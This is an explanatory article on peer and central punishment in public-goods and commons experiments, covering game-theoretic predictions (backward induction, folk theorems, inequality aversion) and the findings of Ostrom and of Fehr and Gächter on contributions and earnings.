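# Punishment in public-goods games and whether it supports collective action

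## What is a public-goods game, and what does punishment add?

A public-goods game is a laboratory game that economists, psychologists and biologists use to study collective action, meaning how people come to pay for things that benefit a whole group. Each player receives some money and decides privately how much of it to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each player earns most by contributing nothing. A player who benefits from the others' contributions without contributing is called a free rider.

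Since the 1990s, researchers have often added a second stage to the game, in which players can pay to reduce one another's earnings after contributions are made. Researchers have disagreed for more than two decades about whether this solves the free-rider problem.

### The payoffs

The economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the game in a general form. Each of n players receives an endowment of y tokens. Player i contributes gᵢ of them and earns

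πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

The marginal per capita return, a, is the amount each group member receives for every token anyone contributes. If the experimenter multiplies total contributions by M and divides the result equally among n members, a equals M/n.

The game is a dilemma when 0 < a < 1 < na. Because a is below 1, a player who contributes a token gets back less than a token, whatever the others do, but the group as a whole gets back more than a token because na is above 1.

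Experiments commonly use four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Each contributed token then earns every player 0.4, including the one who contributed it, for a group total of 1.6. If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps everything while the others contribute everything, that player earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the other three earn 24 each. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them, and each of the others earns 8 less. Four players who care only about their own money should therefore contribute nothing and finish with 20 each, although they could all have earned 32.

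A higher return reduces what a player loses by contributing. The net loss on each contributed token is 0.6 tokens at a return of 0.4 and 0.3 tokens at a return of 0.7. However, in the one-off decisions that *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports, people did not contribute significantly more when the return was higher.

### Public goods and commons

Some of the evidence on punishment comes from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, which are not strictly public goods. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom sorted goods by two properties. Excludability is how easy it is to keep people from using a good, and subtractability is how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom 2009), treats both as matters of degree.

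National defence and weather forecasts are public goods: excluding people is hard, and one person's use takes nothing from anybody else. A common-pool resource, or commons, is just as hard to fence off, but what one person takes is gone for the others. Groundwater basins and fishing grounds belong here. (Food is both excludable and subtractable. A theatre performance is excludable, but one more spectator hardly reduces it.)

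In a commons, people cooperate by holding back instead of giving. Experimenters can build that difference into the game without changing the incentives. Suppose the 80 tokens start in the project and each of the four players may take out up to 20. If one player takes 20 and the others take nothing, the taker earns 44 and the others 24 each, as before. But Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, found that low cooperation was more likely when players had to maintain a good than when they had to provide one. In the maintenance game, players were less willing to repay cooperation with cooperation and more willing to punish.

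Even this taking game lacks subtractability, because the tokens left in the project still pay every member equally. In a fishery, by contrast, the fish one boat catches are no longer there for the next. Results from giving games are a reasonable first guess about a commons, but they need to be tested there separately.

### Why contributions decay

Players usually start by contributing a middling share of their tokens, then give less as the game goes on. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students in Zurich play the four-player, 20-token game for ten rounds, reshuffling the groups every round. The average contribution began at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions, by roughly 0.6 tokens a round. In Fehr and Gächter's version without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of players contributed nothing in the last round.

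The best-known explanation is that most people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. To measure this directly, Fischbacher and Gächter gave each participant a table listing every possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20, and asked how much they would contribute for each. The table entry counted for real money for one randomly chosen member of each group, so a careless answer could lose them money. Of the participants, 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders, who entered zero throughout. Another 12 percent raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them as the others gave more, and the remaining 10 percent fitted no pattern. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found similar results, with conditional cooperation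 predominant, free riding frequent, and people who contribute regardless of the others very rare.

Contributions decline because people, on average, only partly match what others give. If everyone matched the others exactly and expected them to repeat their last contribution, a group that started at 8 tokens would stay there. Averaged over all participants, the tables came to about 1 token plus 0.425 of a token for each token the others gave on average. A group that starts at 8 and follows this rule drops to 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1. Real groups fell more slowly, and Fischbacher and Gächter reproduced their path by accounting for how people revise their expectations only part of the way each round. Free riders speed up the decline, but in the simulations contributions fell even without them.

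In a rival account, players are mostly selfish and confused, and contributions fall as they learn how the game pays. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested this on 616 students in Lausanne by varying what players saw between rounds. Over nine rounds, contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent of the endowment in groups where players saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent where they saw only the others' contributions. Contributions also fell faster when players saw their earnings as well as the others' contributions, although a player who understood the game could have worked the earnings out. When their groupmates were computers, 82 percent of participants contributed something, although this benefited nobody.

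This is evidence against the view that disappointed cooperators explain the whole decline in contributions, but it is weaker evidence that they play no part in it. Contributions fell somewhat faster among players who saw what the others gave than among players who saw nothing. That difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups played without information, which may be too few to detect a real difference.

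Researchers disagree about how confused people are. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that almost everyone understood the game after a compulsory quiz. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied that 74 percent of participants in one of the two studies had still failed another question about the same incentives. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) pointed out that Wang and colleagues had run no comparison group with a shorter quiz.

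Conditional cooperation may itself wear off. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) used a related two-player game and asked players in each of ten rounds how they would respond to every possible choice by their partner. Of the players who began by matching their partner exactly, only 30 percent still mostly did so in the second half. Many had become unconditional free riders, and hardly anyone moved the other way.

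Learning does not explain the newest field evidence well. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed 1,589 borrowing groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Members were jointly liable for each loan and lost access to credit if the group failed to repay. Repayment rates fell during a loan and rose by about 4 percentage points when the next one began, although the members were largely the same and faced the same incentives. If members had simply learned that they could gain by free riding, repayment should not have recovered. Sabin and colleagues attribute the decline to fading effort and motivation. Their setting differs from the standard game in an important way, because repayments must reach a threshold and a single member's payment can therefore decide whether everyone keeps access to credit.

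Punishment could help under either of the two laboratory accounts. In the basic game, a conditional cooperator who meets a free rider can respond only by contributing less, and withdrawing 20 tokens costs every other member 8, including the cooperators. Punishment lets that player target only the free rider. If others punish free riding, a confused player who learns from earnings would learn that keeping the tokens is expensive.

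### Adding a punishment stage

In peer punishment, a group member pays to reduce another member's earnings. Fehr and Gächter added it as a second stage in each round. Players saw what each of the others had contributed, then could simultaneously assign one another up to ten punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of what the target had earned in the first stage. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. If a free rider had earned 44 tokens, a punisher could spend 1 token to destroy 4.4 of them, or 30 to destroy all 44, which is about 1.5 destroyed per token spent.

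Many designs instead use a constant punishment ratio, which is how much the punished person loses for each unit the punisher spends. In the earlier group, the free rider had 44 tokens and the three contributors had 24 each. If the ratio is 3 and each contributor spends 2 tokens on punishment, the free rider loses 18 and falls to 26, and each contributor falls to 22.

The free rider still ends up with more than the punishers. But 26 tokens is less than the 32 that contributing would have brought, so a player who expected this punishment would have done better to contribute. Free riding gains 12 tokens in this game, and the three contributors can remove that gain by spending just over 4 tokens between them. At a ratio of 1, they would need to spend more than 12.

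The punishers get nothing back for their 2 tokens within the round, which is why standard theory predicts that selfish players will never punish.

### Peer punishment and central sanctions

Groups can also use a central sanction, a penalty that an authority or a jointly financed fund imposes. The literature often calls the jointly financed kind pool punishment. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compared it with peer punishment in groups of five, using the same fine-to-fee ratio of 2 for both. A peer punisher paid €0.50 for each person punished, and that person lost €1. A player who supported the central sanction, which participants knew as the "police", paid €0.50 once, and every free rider then lost €1 for each player who had paid.

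The two arrangements differ in timing as much as in price. Peer punishers decided after seeing who had contributed, while supporters of the police had to pay before they knew whether there would be anyone to punish. Supporting the police costs €0.50 whether the group has two free riders or none, while punishing free riders personally costs €1 if there are two and nothing if there are none.

### Contributions and earnings are separate questions

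Punishment can raise contributions and still leave the group poorer, because it destroys money at both ends. A useful yardstick is normalized efficiency, which puts a group's earnings after all costs on a scale where 0 is what it earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns under full cooperation without punishment. The four-player example gives these values:

| Outcome | Tokens contributed | Group earnings | Normalized efficiency |
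|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 80 | 128 | 1.00 |
| One free rides, nobody punishes | 60 | 116 | 0.75 |
| One free rides, three punish | 60 | 92 | 0.25 |
| Nobody contributes | 0 | 80 | 0.00 |

The round of punishment costs the group 24 tokens, because the punishers spend 6 and the free rider loses 18 that nobody receives. If the free rider contributes fully from then on, the group earns 12 more per round than it did with one free rider, and recovers the cost in two rounds. If contributions would otherwise have collapsed to zero, the gain is 48 per round, and the group recovers the cost within one round. If the free rider does not change, the group never recovers it. So the effect on earnings depends on how often people have to punish, how long the group stays together and how far contributions would have fallen without punishment.

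Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, measured how punishment affects contributions and efficiency across 360 experimental conditions with 7,100 participants. They ran each version of the game with and without punishment. In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment but lowered normalized efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave, punishment again raised contributions, and the loss of efficiency was smaller and statistically borderline. The effect on efficiency varied widely between versions of the game. In the second wave, punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

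## Why does game theory predict that nobody will punish?

If everyone expects the contributors to punish free riding heavily enough, everyone contributes and nobody has to pay for punishment. But if someone free rides anyway, a selfish contributor would rather keep the money than spend it on punishment.

### Backward induction

Suppose the players know that the game lasts ten rounds. Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back from it.

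The last move is the punishment stage of round ten. Say one player has kept everything and the other three have contributed. A contributor who pays to punish gets nothing back, because there is no later round in which the free rider could contribute more. A selfish contributor therefore spends nothing on punishment.

One step earlier, the players decide what to contribute in round ten. They can all work out that nobody will punish, so the punishment stage doesn't affect their choice. Each player still loses 0.6 for every token they contribute, so all four keep their tokens.

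In round nine, punishing could benefit the punisher only by changing what people do in round ten. But they will keep their tokens in round ten whatever happens, so punishing in round nine is also a loss. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round, so nobody punishes, and therefore nobody contributes. Each player finishes with 200 tokens, although full cooperation would have earned each of them 320.

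The prediction that nobody will punish relies on subgame perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. "Everyone contributes, and everyone punishes anyone who does not" is a Nash equilibrium even in a single round, because nobody has to pay for punishment while everyone contributes. Game theorists discard it because players would do better not to carry out the threat. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, nobody could gain by changing strategy at any point the game might reach, including points it never reaches.

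According to Fehr and Gächter, the prediction requires that players care only about their own money and can reason backwards. Both facts must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. The players must also know when the game ends. In the game itself, punishing must always cost the punisher something, and the last round must have only one equilibrium. Each of the main replies to the prediction drops one of these conditions.

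| Condition dropped | Reply | Why players contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The players know which round is last | Folk theorem | Free riding now brings losses later |
| Selfishness is common knowledge | Games with incomplete information | Selfish players gain by passing for cooperators |
| Punishing costs something and the last round has one equilibrium | Several equilibria; ostracism | The players can credibly threaten someone with a bad last round |
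| All players are selfish | Inequality aversion; anger | Some players will punish at a loss |

### The second-order free-rider problem

Backward induction rules out punishment because punishing cannot change what people do later. A separate argument applies even if punishment works perfectly.

Suppose that punishing a free rider once makes that player contribute all 20 tokens in the next and final round. Each of the three contributors then gains 8 tokens, or 24 between them. At a punishment ratio of 1, the punishment costs about 12 tokens, so none of them would pay for it alone. At a ratio of 3, it costs just over 4, so any one of them would be better off paying than letting the free riding continue. Each would be better off still if somebody else paid. A contributor who leaves others to pay for punishment is a second-order free rider.

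The problem grew out of a debate about the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that members of large groups contribute only if they face selective incentives, meaning rewards for contributing or penalties for not contributing. In *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, the sociologist Oliver (1980) pointed out that somebody has to supply these incentives, and because supplying them benefits the whole group, people can free ride on that too. Oliver credits Frohlich and Oppenheimer with developing the point in 1970, and they took it as a reason to dismiss selective incentives altogether. Oliver thought this went too far, because punishing and contributing have different costs and benefits, so a person may gain from punishing even when they would lose by contributing, as in the example with a ratio of 3.

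Oliver also noticed that rewards and penalties can give people the same incentive to cooperate but differ in what they cost those who supply them. Suppliers must reward everyone who cooperates but penalize only those who do not. In the four-player game, rewarding each contributor with just over 12 tokens would cost more than the 48 tokens that the group gains each round by cooperating. Threatening to take just over 12 tokens from anyone who does not contribute costs nothing as long as everyone contributes.

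In 1986, the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied the costs of sanctioning in experiments. In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, the sociologist Heckathorn (1989) compared people's willingness to sanction with their willingness to contribute and found the willingness to sanction surprisingly robust. Heckathorn argued that hypocrisy, in which free riders push others to contribute, can help start collective action. In the example with a ratio of 3, a free rider who pays just over 4 tokens to turn another free rider into a contributor gains 8 without contributing.

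An obvious remedy is to punish people who fail to punish, but somebody has to pay for that too. Shinada and Yamagishi (2007), in *Punishing Free-riders*, describe the common answer that the cost shrinks at each higher level of punishment until people can bear it. They add that punishment may increase cooperation beyond its direct effect on free riders, because it reassures conditional cooperators that others will contribute.

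To separate the two effects, they gave Japanese students 800 yen each in a one-off, three-person game. The students contributed 240 yen on average when there were no fines, 346 when a student was the only player who could be fined, and 435 when all three players could be. The last increase suggests that reassurance about the other players matters. Because the experimenter imposed the fines and no player had to pay for them, the experiment shows how punishment affects contributions but not whether players would punish each other at their own expense.

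### When nobody knows which round is last

Selfish players can cooperate if there is always a chance of another round. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the current one. Suppose all four players contribute everything until somebody fails to, and after that nobody contributes again. A player who always contributes expects 32/(1 − δ) tokens in total. A player who free rides from the first round gets 44 tokens in that round and 20 in each later one, for an expected total of 44 + 20δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is at least as good when δ is at least 1/2. The players need no punishment stage, because they penalise free riding by withdrawing their own contributions.

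A punishment stage makes cooperation possible in shorter games. Suppose each contributor spends 2 tokens to punish a free rider, each token removes 3 from the free rider, and everyone then goes back to contributing. If any contributor fails to punish, contributions stop for good. A punished free rider earns 26 tokens instead of 32, so free riding is never profitable. A contributor who doesn't punish saves 2 tokens now but loses 12 in every later round, so punishing is worthwhile when 12δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/7. Purely selfish players would carry out this threat. But they would need to see who had punished, and Fehr and Gächter's participants could not.

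These are simple cases of the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a general version for infinitely repeated games in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Roughly, if players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others could force on them.

That leaves many outcomes, most of them not especially cooperative. Guala's *Reciprocity* (2012) gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose one player cooperates on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the other on the remaining four days. They average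 about 1.71 and 1.29 a day. Both averages are higher than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so this arrangement can be an equilibrium even though the players never cooperate on the same day. The theorem therefore shows that selfish players can cooperate, but gives no reason to expect that they will.

Guala also says that repeated play is likely to help only if people care enough about the future, the group is small, and information about who cooperated circulates freely and accurately. Group size matters partly because withdrawing cooperation hurts the other cooperators as well as the free rider.

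### When everyone knows which round is last

A known end does less damage to cooperation if the last stage has both a good and a bad equilibrium. For example, the public-goods game could have a final stage in which each player chooses A or B. Everyone gets 15 tokens if all choose A, and nobody gets anything otherwise. All choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is all choosing B, because a player who switches alone gains nothing. The group can agree to choose B if anyone free rides in round ten, and A otherwise. A free rider would then lose 15 tokens, more than the 12 gained by free riding. The threat is credible because nobody can do better by choosing A when the others choose B.

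Benoit and Krishna (1985, *Finitely Repeated Games*) proved a folk theorem for games with a fixed number of rounds, and Smith (1995, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*) established exactly when it holds. The theorem does not apply to the standard public-goods game with punishment, because selfish players have only one rational choice in the last round.

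Ostracism can provide a credible threat. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) analyses a model in which each round opens with a vote where any member can expel any other for that round. The remaining members then choose whether to cooperate or defect. Expelling a cooperator normally hurts the group, since a larger group of cooperators produces more per head. But everyone defects in the last round, so a smaller group loses nothing and the members are willing to expel whoever defected in the round before. If a player loses more by being expelled than by cooperating, and the players do not discount the future much, this threat keeps everyone cooperating until the last round.

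The same threat also works in earlier rounds, when expelling someone does cost the group. Members expel defectors and anyone who failed to vote against a defector. A member who spares a defector shares the benefit with the whole group but bears the penalty alone. This also solves the second-order problem, provided that voting is free.

The result depends heavily on that condition. In the last round the members are exactly indifferent about expelling anyone, so even a small direct cost would stop them, and cooperation would unravel from there. A small direct benefit, such as a share of the outcast's property, would lead them to expel innocent members. The result does not apply to the peer punishment that Fehr and Gächter studied, which always has a direct cost. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest adding "a little morality", a slight pleasure in expelling wrongdoers. This makes the cooperative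 outcome the only equilibrium and can outweigh small costs, but the players are then no longer purely selfish.

Ostracism can also enforce bad customs. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's two-round example, six players can follow a custom that pays each of them 25 or choose a better behaviour that pays each of them 100. Without ostracism, they choose the better behaviour in both rounds and earn 200 each. With ostracism, they may all follow the custom in the first round for fear of expulsion, and earn 125 each over the two rounds. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen mention a refusal to hire Black workers as one custom that groups might sustain this way.

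Ostracism also requires members to know who has cheated. In the model in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller 2016), people learn this from the victims, who may prefer to start cheating too rather than report honestly. If the community shuns cheats permanently, this temptation is so strong that ostracism produces no more cooperation than each pair could enforce alone. Communities that eventually forgive cheats can sustain more cooperation.

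Cooperation can also survive a known end if players are uncertain about one another. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen cite a 1982 result by Kreps and colleagues that a selfish player may cooperate until shortly before the end if there is even a slight chance that the opponent will cooperate for as long as the player does. The selfish player does so to keep the opponent cooperating. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the idea to a much wider range of outcomes in long games where the players are almost certainly selfish.

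### Players who dislike unequal earnings

Other economists dropped the assumption that everyone is selfish. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike earning more. If xᵢ is player i's money, that player's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

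where the sums run over the other players. The parameter α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1.

Without punishment, such people are easily discouraged from contributing. At a return of 0.4, contributing a token costs a player 0.6 in money and reduces their discomfort at being ahead by at most β, so anyone with β below 0.6 contributes nothing. If a group of n people includes k players with β that low, nobody contributes when k/(n − 1) is greater than a/2, where a is the return. In a group of four, one such player is enough to stop all contributions, since 1/3 is greater than 0.2.

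With punishment, a few fair-minded players can hold the group together. Let n′ players be enforcers, and let the rest be selfish. Write c for what a punisher pays to destroy one token, which is 1 divided by the punishment ratio. Full contribution is an equilibrium if every enforcer has a + β ≥ 1 and

c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)]

With three enforcers (α = 1 and β = 0.6), one selfish player, and a ratio of 3, the right-hand side is 1/2.8, or about 0.36. Since c is 0.33, the condition holds. If the selfish player keeps everything, they earn 44 before punishment and each enforcer earns 24. Each enforcer then spends 2.5 tokens on punishment, the selfish player loses 22.5, and all four finish with 21.5. The selfish player would have earned 32 by contributing.

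The enforcers would carry out this threat. If one of them spent a token less on punishment, the free rider would be 3 tokens richer and end up 2 tokens ahead of that enforcer, which would feel like losing 0.67 tokens. The enforcer would also end up a token ahead of each of the other two enforcers, which would feel like losing another 0.4 tokens. These losses total 1.07 tokens, more than the one token saved.

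A lone enforcer at the same ratio would never punish, however large α is. Spending a token narrows the gap with the free rider by 2 but puts the enforcer one token further behind each of the two contributors who don't punish. These effects cancel, leaving only the cost of the token. The second-order problem therefore remains in this model, and fair-minded people can resent the contributors who leave the punishing to them.

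When punishment is cheaper, one player can be enough to sustain full contribution. In Fehr and Schmidt's example, that player has α of at least 1.5 and β of at least 0.6, which by their condition requires punishment to take more than 5 units from its target for each unit the punisher spends. They estimated how common such preferences are from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. On those estimates, 61.1 percent of randomly drawn groups of four could sustain full contribution with punishment. Without punishment, at a return of 0.5, only 2.56 percent would contain four players willing to contribute.

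The 61.1 percent is only a rough guide. In the experiment that Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain, a token spent on punishment never destroyed more than 4.4 tokens, so a lone enforcer with α = 1.5 would not have been enough. Zero contribution also remains an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on full contribution because it gives everyone equal payoffs and is best for all of them, but this is an extra assumption about how people coordinate.

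### Anger and credible threats

People may also punish because they are angry. Jack Hirshleifer in 1987 and Robert Frank in 1988 proposed that emotions make threats credible. Once the damage is done, a contributor gains nothing by punishing a free rider, but an angry one will do it anyway. If potential free riders expect this, they contribute, and the angry person seldom has to punish. Fehr and Gächter illustrate the idea with the American fuel shortage of 1979, when drivers fought people who pushed into petrol queues, although they were unlikely to meet them again. This does not settle whether natural selection would preserve such a temper.

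Anger and inequality aversion lead to different behaviour when punishment is expensive. At a ratio of 1, a punisher loses as much as the target and the gap between them stays the same, so Fehr and Schmidt's enforcers would not punish. Someone who is angry and wants a free rider to suffer for behaving badly might still punish. *Fairness and Retaliation* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) describes a lasting disagreement among researchers about whether people retaliate in response to unequal outcomes, hostile intentions or the kind of person they think they face.

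### Strong and weak reciprocity

Guala sorts explanations of cooperation into two rival theories. Under weak reciprocity, people reward and penalise others only when doing so benefits them in the long run, as in the folk theorem. Under strong reciprocity, people are ready to cooperate with cooperators and to punish free riders even when they will never benefit from it. The best-known advocates of strong reciprocity include the economists Samuel Bowles, Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr.

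Evidence that people pay to punish in a lasting group does not distinguish between these theories, because selfish players would do the same in the example when δ is at least 1/7. A test needs cases where the punisher has nothing to gain later, such as the last round of a game with a known end or a single meeting between anonymous strangers. Punishment should disappear in these cases once people understand the game if weak reciprocity explains it, but continue if strong reciprocity does.

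Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment around this difference. In one version they reshuffled 24 participants into new groups every round, and in a stricter version no two participants met twice. Even when groups stayed together, the computer shuffled the list of other members' contributions, so nobody could follow one person's record or take revenge for an earlier round.

Punishment did occur under these conditions, which is evidence that strong reciprocity motivates people. Some researchers instead attribute it to bounded rationality, meaning that players had not fully worked out or learned what was in their interest. If this explanation is right, punishment between strangers should fade as players gain experience.

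Guala accepts that such experiments can measure a willingness to punish but denies that they can show what sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. For that, researchers need to find out whether people in real communities punish free riders individually, at a loss to themselves, or rely on institutions that coordinate punishment and keep that loss small.

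## What did the first punishment experiments find?

In laboratory experiments, many people paid to punish others, which selfish players should never do. An early example is Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 study, *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*. Students in groups of four could contribute to a public good and also to a fund that fined whichever member had contributed least. They paid into the fund, and cooperation rose. Students who distrusted other people contributed less to the public good than the rest when there was no fund, but paid more into the fund when there was one.

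Yamagishi's fund was a central sanction. The best-known early experiment in which individuals punished one another came six years later and concerned a commons.

### Sanctions and talk in a harvesting game

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied whether people who share a resource can keep an agreement without an outside authority to enforce it. They compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine one another, and groups that could do both.

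In every round, eight players received either 10 or 25 tokens each and decided how many to spend on harvesting a shared resource. The remaining tokens earned a fixed return. In the payoff function given in *Appropriating the Commons* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002), a group that spends X tokens on harvesting gains 18X − 0.25X² more than those tokens would have earned at the fixed return. A player who spends x of the tokens gets a proportional share of this gain, x(18 − 0.25X). The group's gain is largest at 36 tokens and falls to zero at 72. If all eight players maximise their own share, each spends 8 tokens, and the total of 64 produces only 39 percent of the largest possible gain.

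Cheating is more tempting for players with more tokens. If the other seven players each spend 4.5 tokens, an equal share of the ideal total of 36, a player who does the same gains 40.5. A player who spends 10 instead gains about 76, and one who spends 20 gains more than 100, but only players with 25 tokens can spend that many.

*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives the results for groups with 25 tokens per player, drawing on a 1994 book by the same three researchers. Net yield is the group's gain from harvesting as a percentage of the largest possible gain.

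| What players could do | Net yield before fees and fines | Net yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | 21 |
| Talk once | 55 | 55 |
| Talk before every round | 73 | 73 |
| Fine one another, without talking | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once, then fine under a system the experimenters imposed | 85 | 67 |
| Talk once, then fine under a system the group voted for | 93 | 90 |

When players could not talk to each other, groups with fines ended up worse off than groups without them. Fining raised the yield by 16 percentage points, but the fines and the fees for imposing them cost 28 points. Players mostly fined the heaviest harvesters, and did so more when fining was cheap. They also seemed to fine people they suspected of fining them.

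Talk alone more than doubled the yield, although nobody could enforce a promise. Players used the time to work out how many tokens would earn the group most and to agree on how to divide them. Ostrom cites a 1995 experiment by Moir in which simply telling players the best plan changed their behaviour for only one round. Falk and colleagues offer a reason why talking could help more. If enough players dislike unequal earnings, there are equilibria in which everyone holds back and others in which everyone overharvests. Players who talk can assure one another that they will hold back, which Moir's players could not do.

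The groups that voted for fines did best and rarely needed to use them. Their members broke the agreement in 4 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent in groups that talked once and had no fines. But groups willing to vote for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the vote may not fully explain why they did better than groups on which the experimenters imposed fines.

These experiments could not rule out self-interest as a reason to punish. The same eight players stayed together and did not know how many rounds they would play. Each player also had an identifying number, so the others could track that player's record. A selfish player could therefore have paid to fine someone in the hope of a better harvest later.

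### Fixed groups and reshuffled groups

Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment, published in 2000, to remove these incentives. In the main sessions, 112 students from fields other than economics played in groups of four. Forty of them stayed in the same group throughout, while the computer reshuffled the other 72 every round. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The order varied, and players learned about the second set only after finishing the first.

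Players paid more per point when they assigned many points to the same person, so punishment was cheaper when several people shared it. Three players who each assigned two points to a free rider would destroy 60 percent of that person's earnings for 6 tokens in total, while one player acting alone would have to pay 12.

Contributions were far higher when players could punish. The table shows averages out of 20 tokens.

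| Groups and rounds | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5 percent of players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same players contributed nothing in the last round without it. One group went from no contributions in the last round without punishment to full contributions in the last round with it. However, two of the ten groups ended with averages of 13.5 and 10.5 tokens despite punishment.

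Reshuffled groups never settled on a common standard. In their last round with punishment, contributions ranged across the whole scale, and only 14 percent of players made the most common choice, 15 tokens. Selfish players have the same incentives in the last round whether or not their group has stayed together, but players in fixed groups contributed about 6 tokens more in that round, presumably because they had learned what to expect from one another.

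The prospect of punishment also changed behaviour before anyone had been punished. Average contributions jumped in the first round after Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment and dropped in the first round after they removed it.

### Who was punished, and how hard

Players received more punishment the further their contributions fell below the average of the other three group members. In fixed groups, players who fell short by more than 14 tokens received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about 68 percent of their first-stage earnings. That penalty would leave a lone free rider among full contributors with about 14 tokens, less than half of what the player would have earned by contributing.

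Fehr and Gächter estimated that for each token a player contributed below the others' average, the player received about 0.42 more punishment points in fixed groups and 0.24 more in reshuffled ones. Players who contributed more than the average also received some punishment, but the amount did not depend systematically on how much more they gave. Between 60 and 70 percent of all punishment went from higher contributors to lower ones.

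People usually contributed more after being punished. In fixed groups, punished players who had contributed less than the maximum gave more in the next round in 89 percent of cases, with an average increase of 4.6 tokens. In reshuffled groups, the figures were 78 percent and 3.8 tokens. Some of these players might have contributed more anyway, since a player who has just given very little has more room to go up than down. The much larger gap in contributions between rounds with and without punishment is better evidence that punishment raised contributions.

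In the first round, groups earned about 40 percent less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups were earning more with punishment by the fourth round, and reshuffled groups by the ninth. By the last round, punishment raised earnings by about 20 percent in fixed groups and about 10 percent in reshuffled ones. Studies with other designs have found very different effects on earnings.

### Could punishers have expected a reward?

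Players learned how much punishment they had received in total, but not who had assigned it. A selfish player therefore couldn't gain a reputation for toughness by punishing, and it was hard to retaliate against a particular punisher.

In fixed groups, however, punishers could still gain if free riders contributed more in the next round. Reshuffling removed most of this benefit, because punishers were unlikely to meet the same people again and would not recognise them if they did. To remove the rest, Fehr and Gächter had another 48 students play the stricter version, in which no two players met twice. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary reshuffled groups. Players punished low contributors just as heavily, and some did so even in the last round.

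In 2002, the same two economists published a larger study of this kind, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, in *Nature*. They had 240 students play six rounds with punishment and six without, and again no two players met twice in the same condition. Each token spent on punishment now removed 3 from its target. More than four-fifths of the students punished somebody at least once, and contributions were again much higher when players could punish. Punishment is "altruistic" in this sense because it costs the punisher money and benefits the people whom the free rider meets next, whether or not the punisher intends to help them.

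### What happens to the selfish-player prediction

Players punished strangers in the last round, so the assumptions that all players care only about their own money and that they understand the game can't both be true. Fehr and Gächter reject the assumption that all players care only about their own money.

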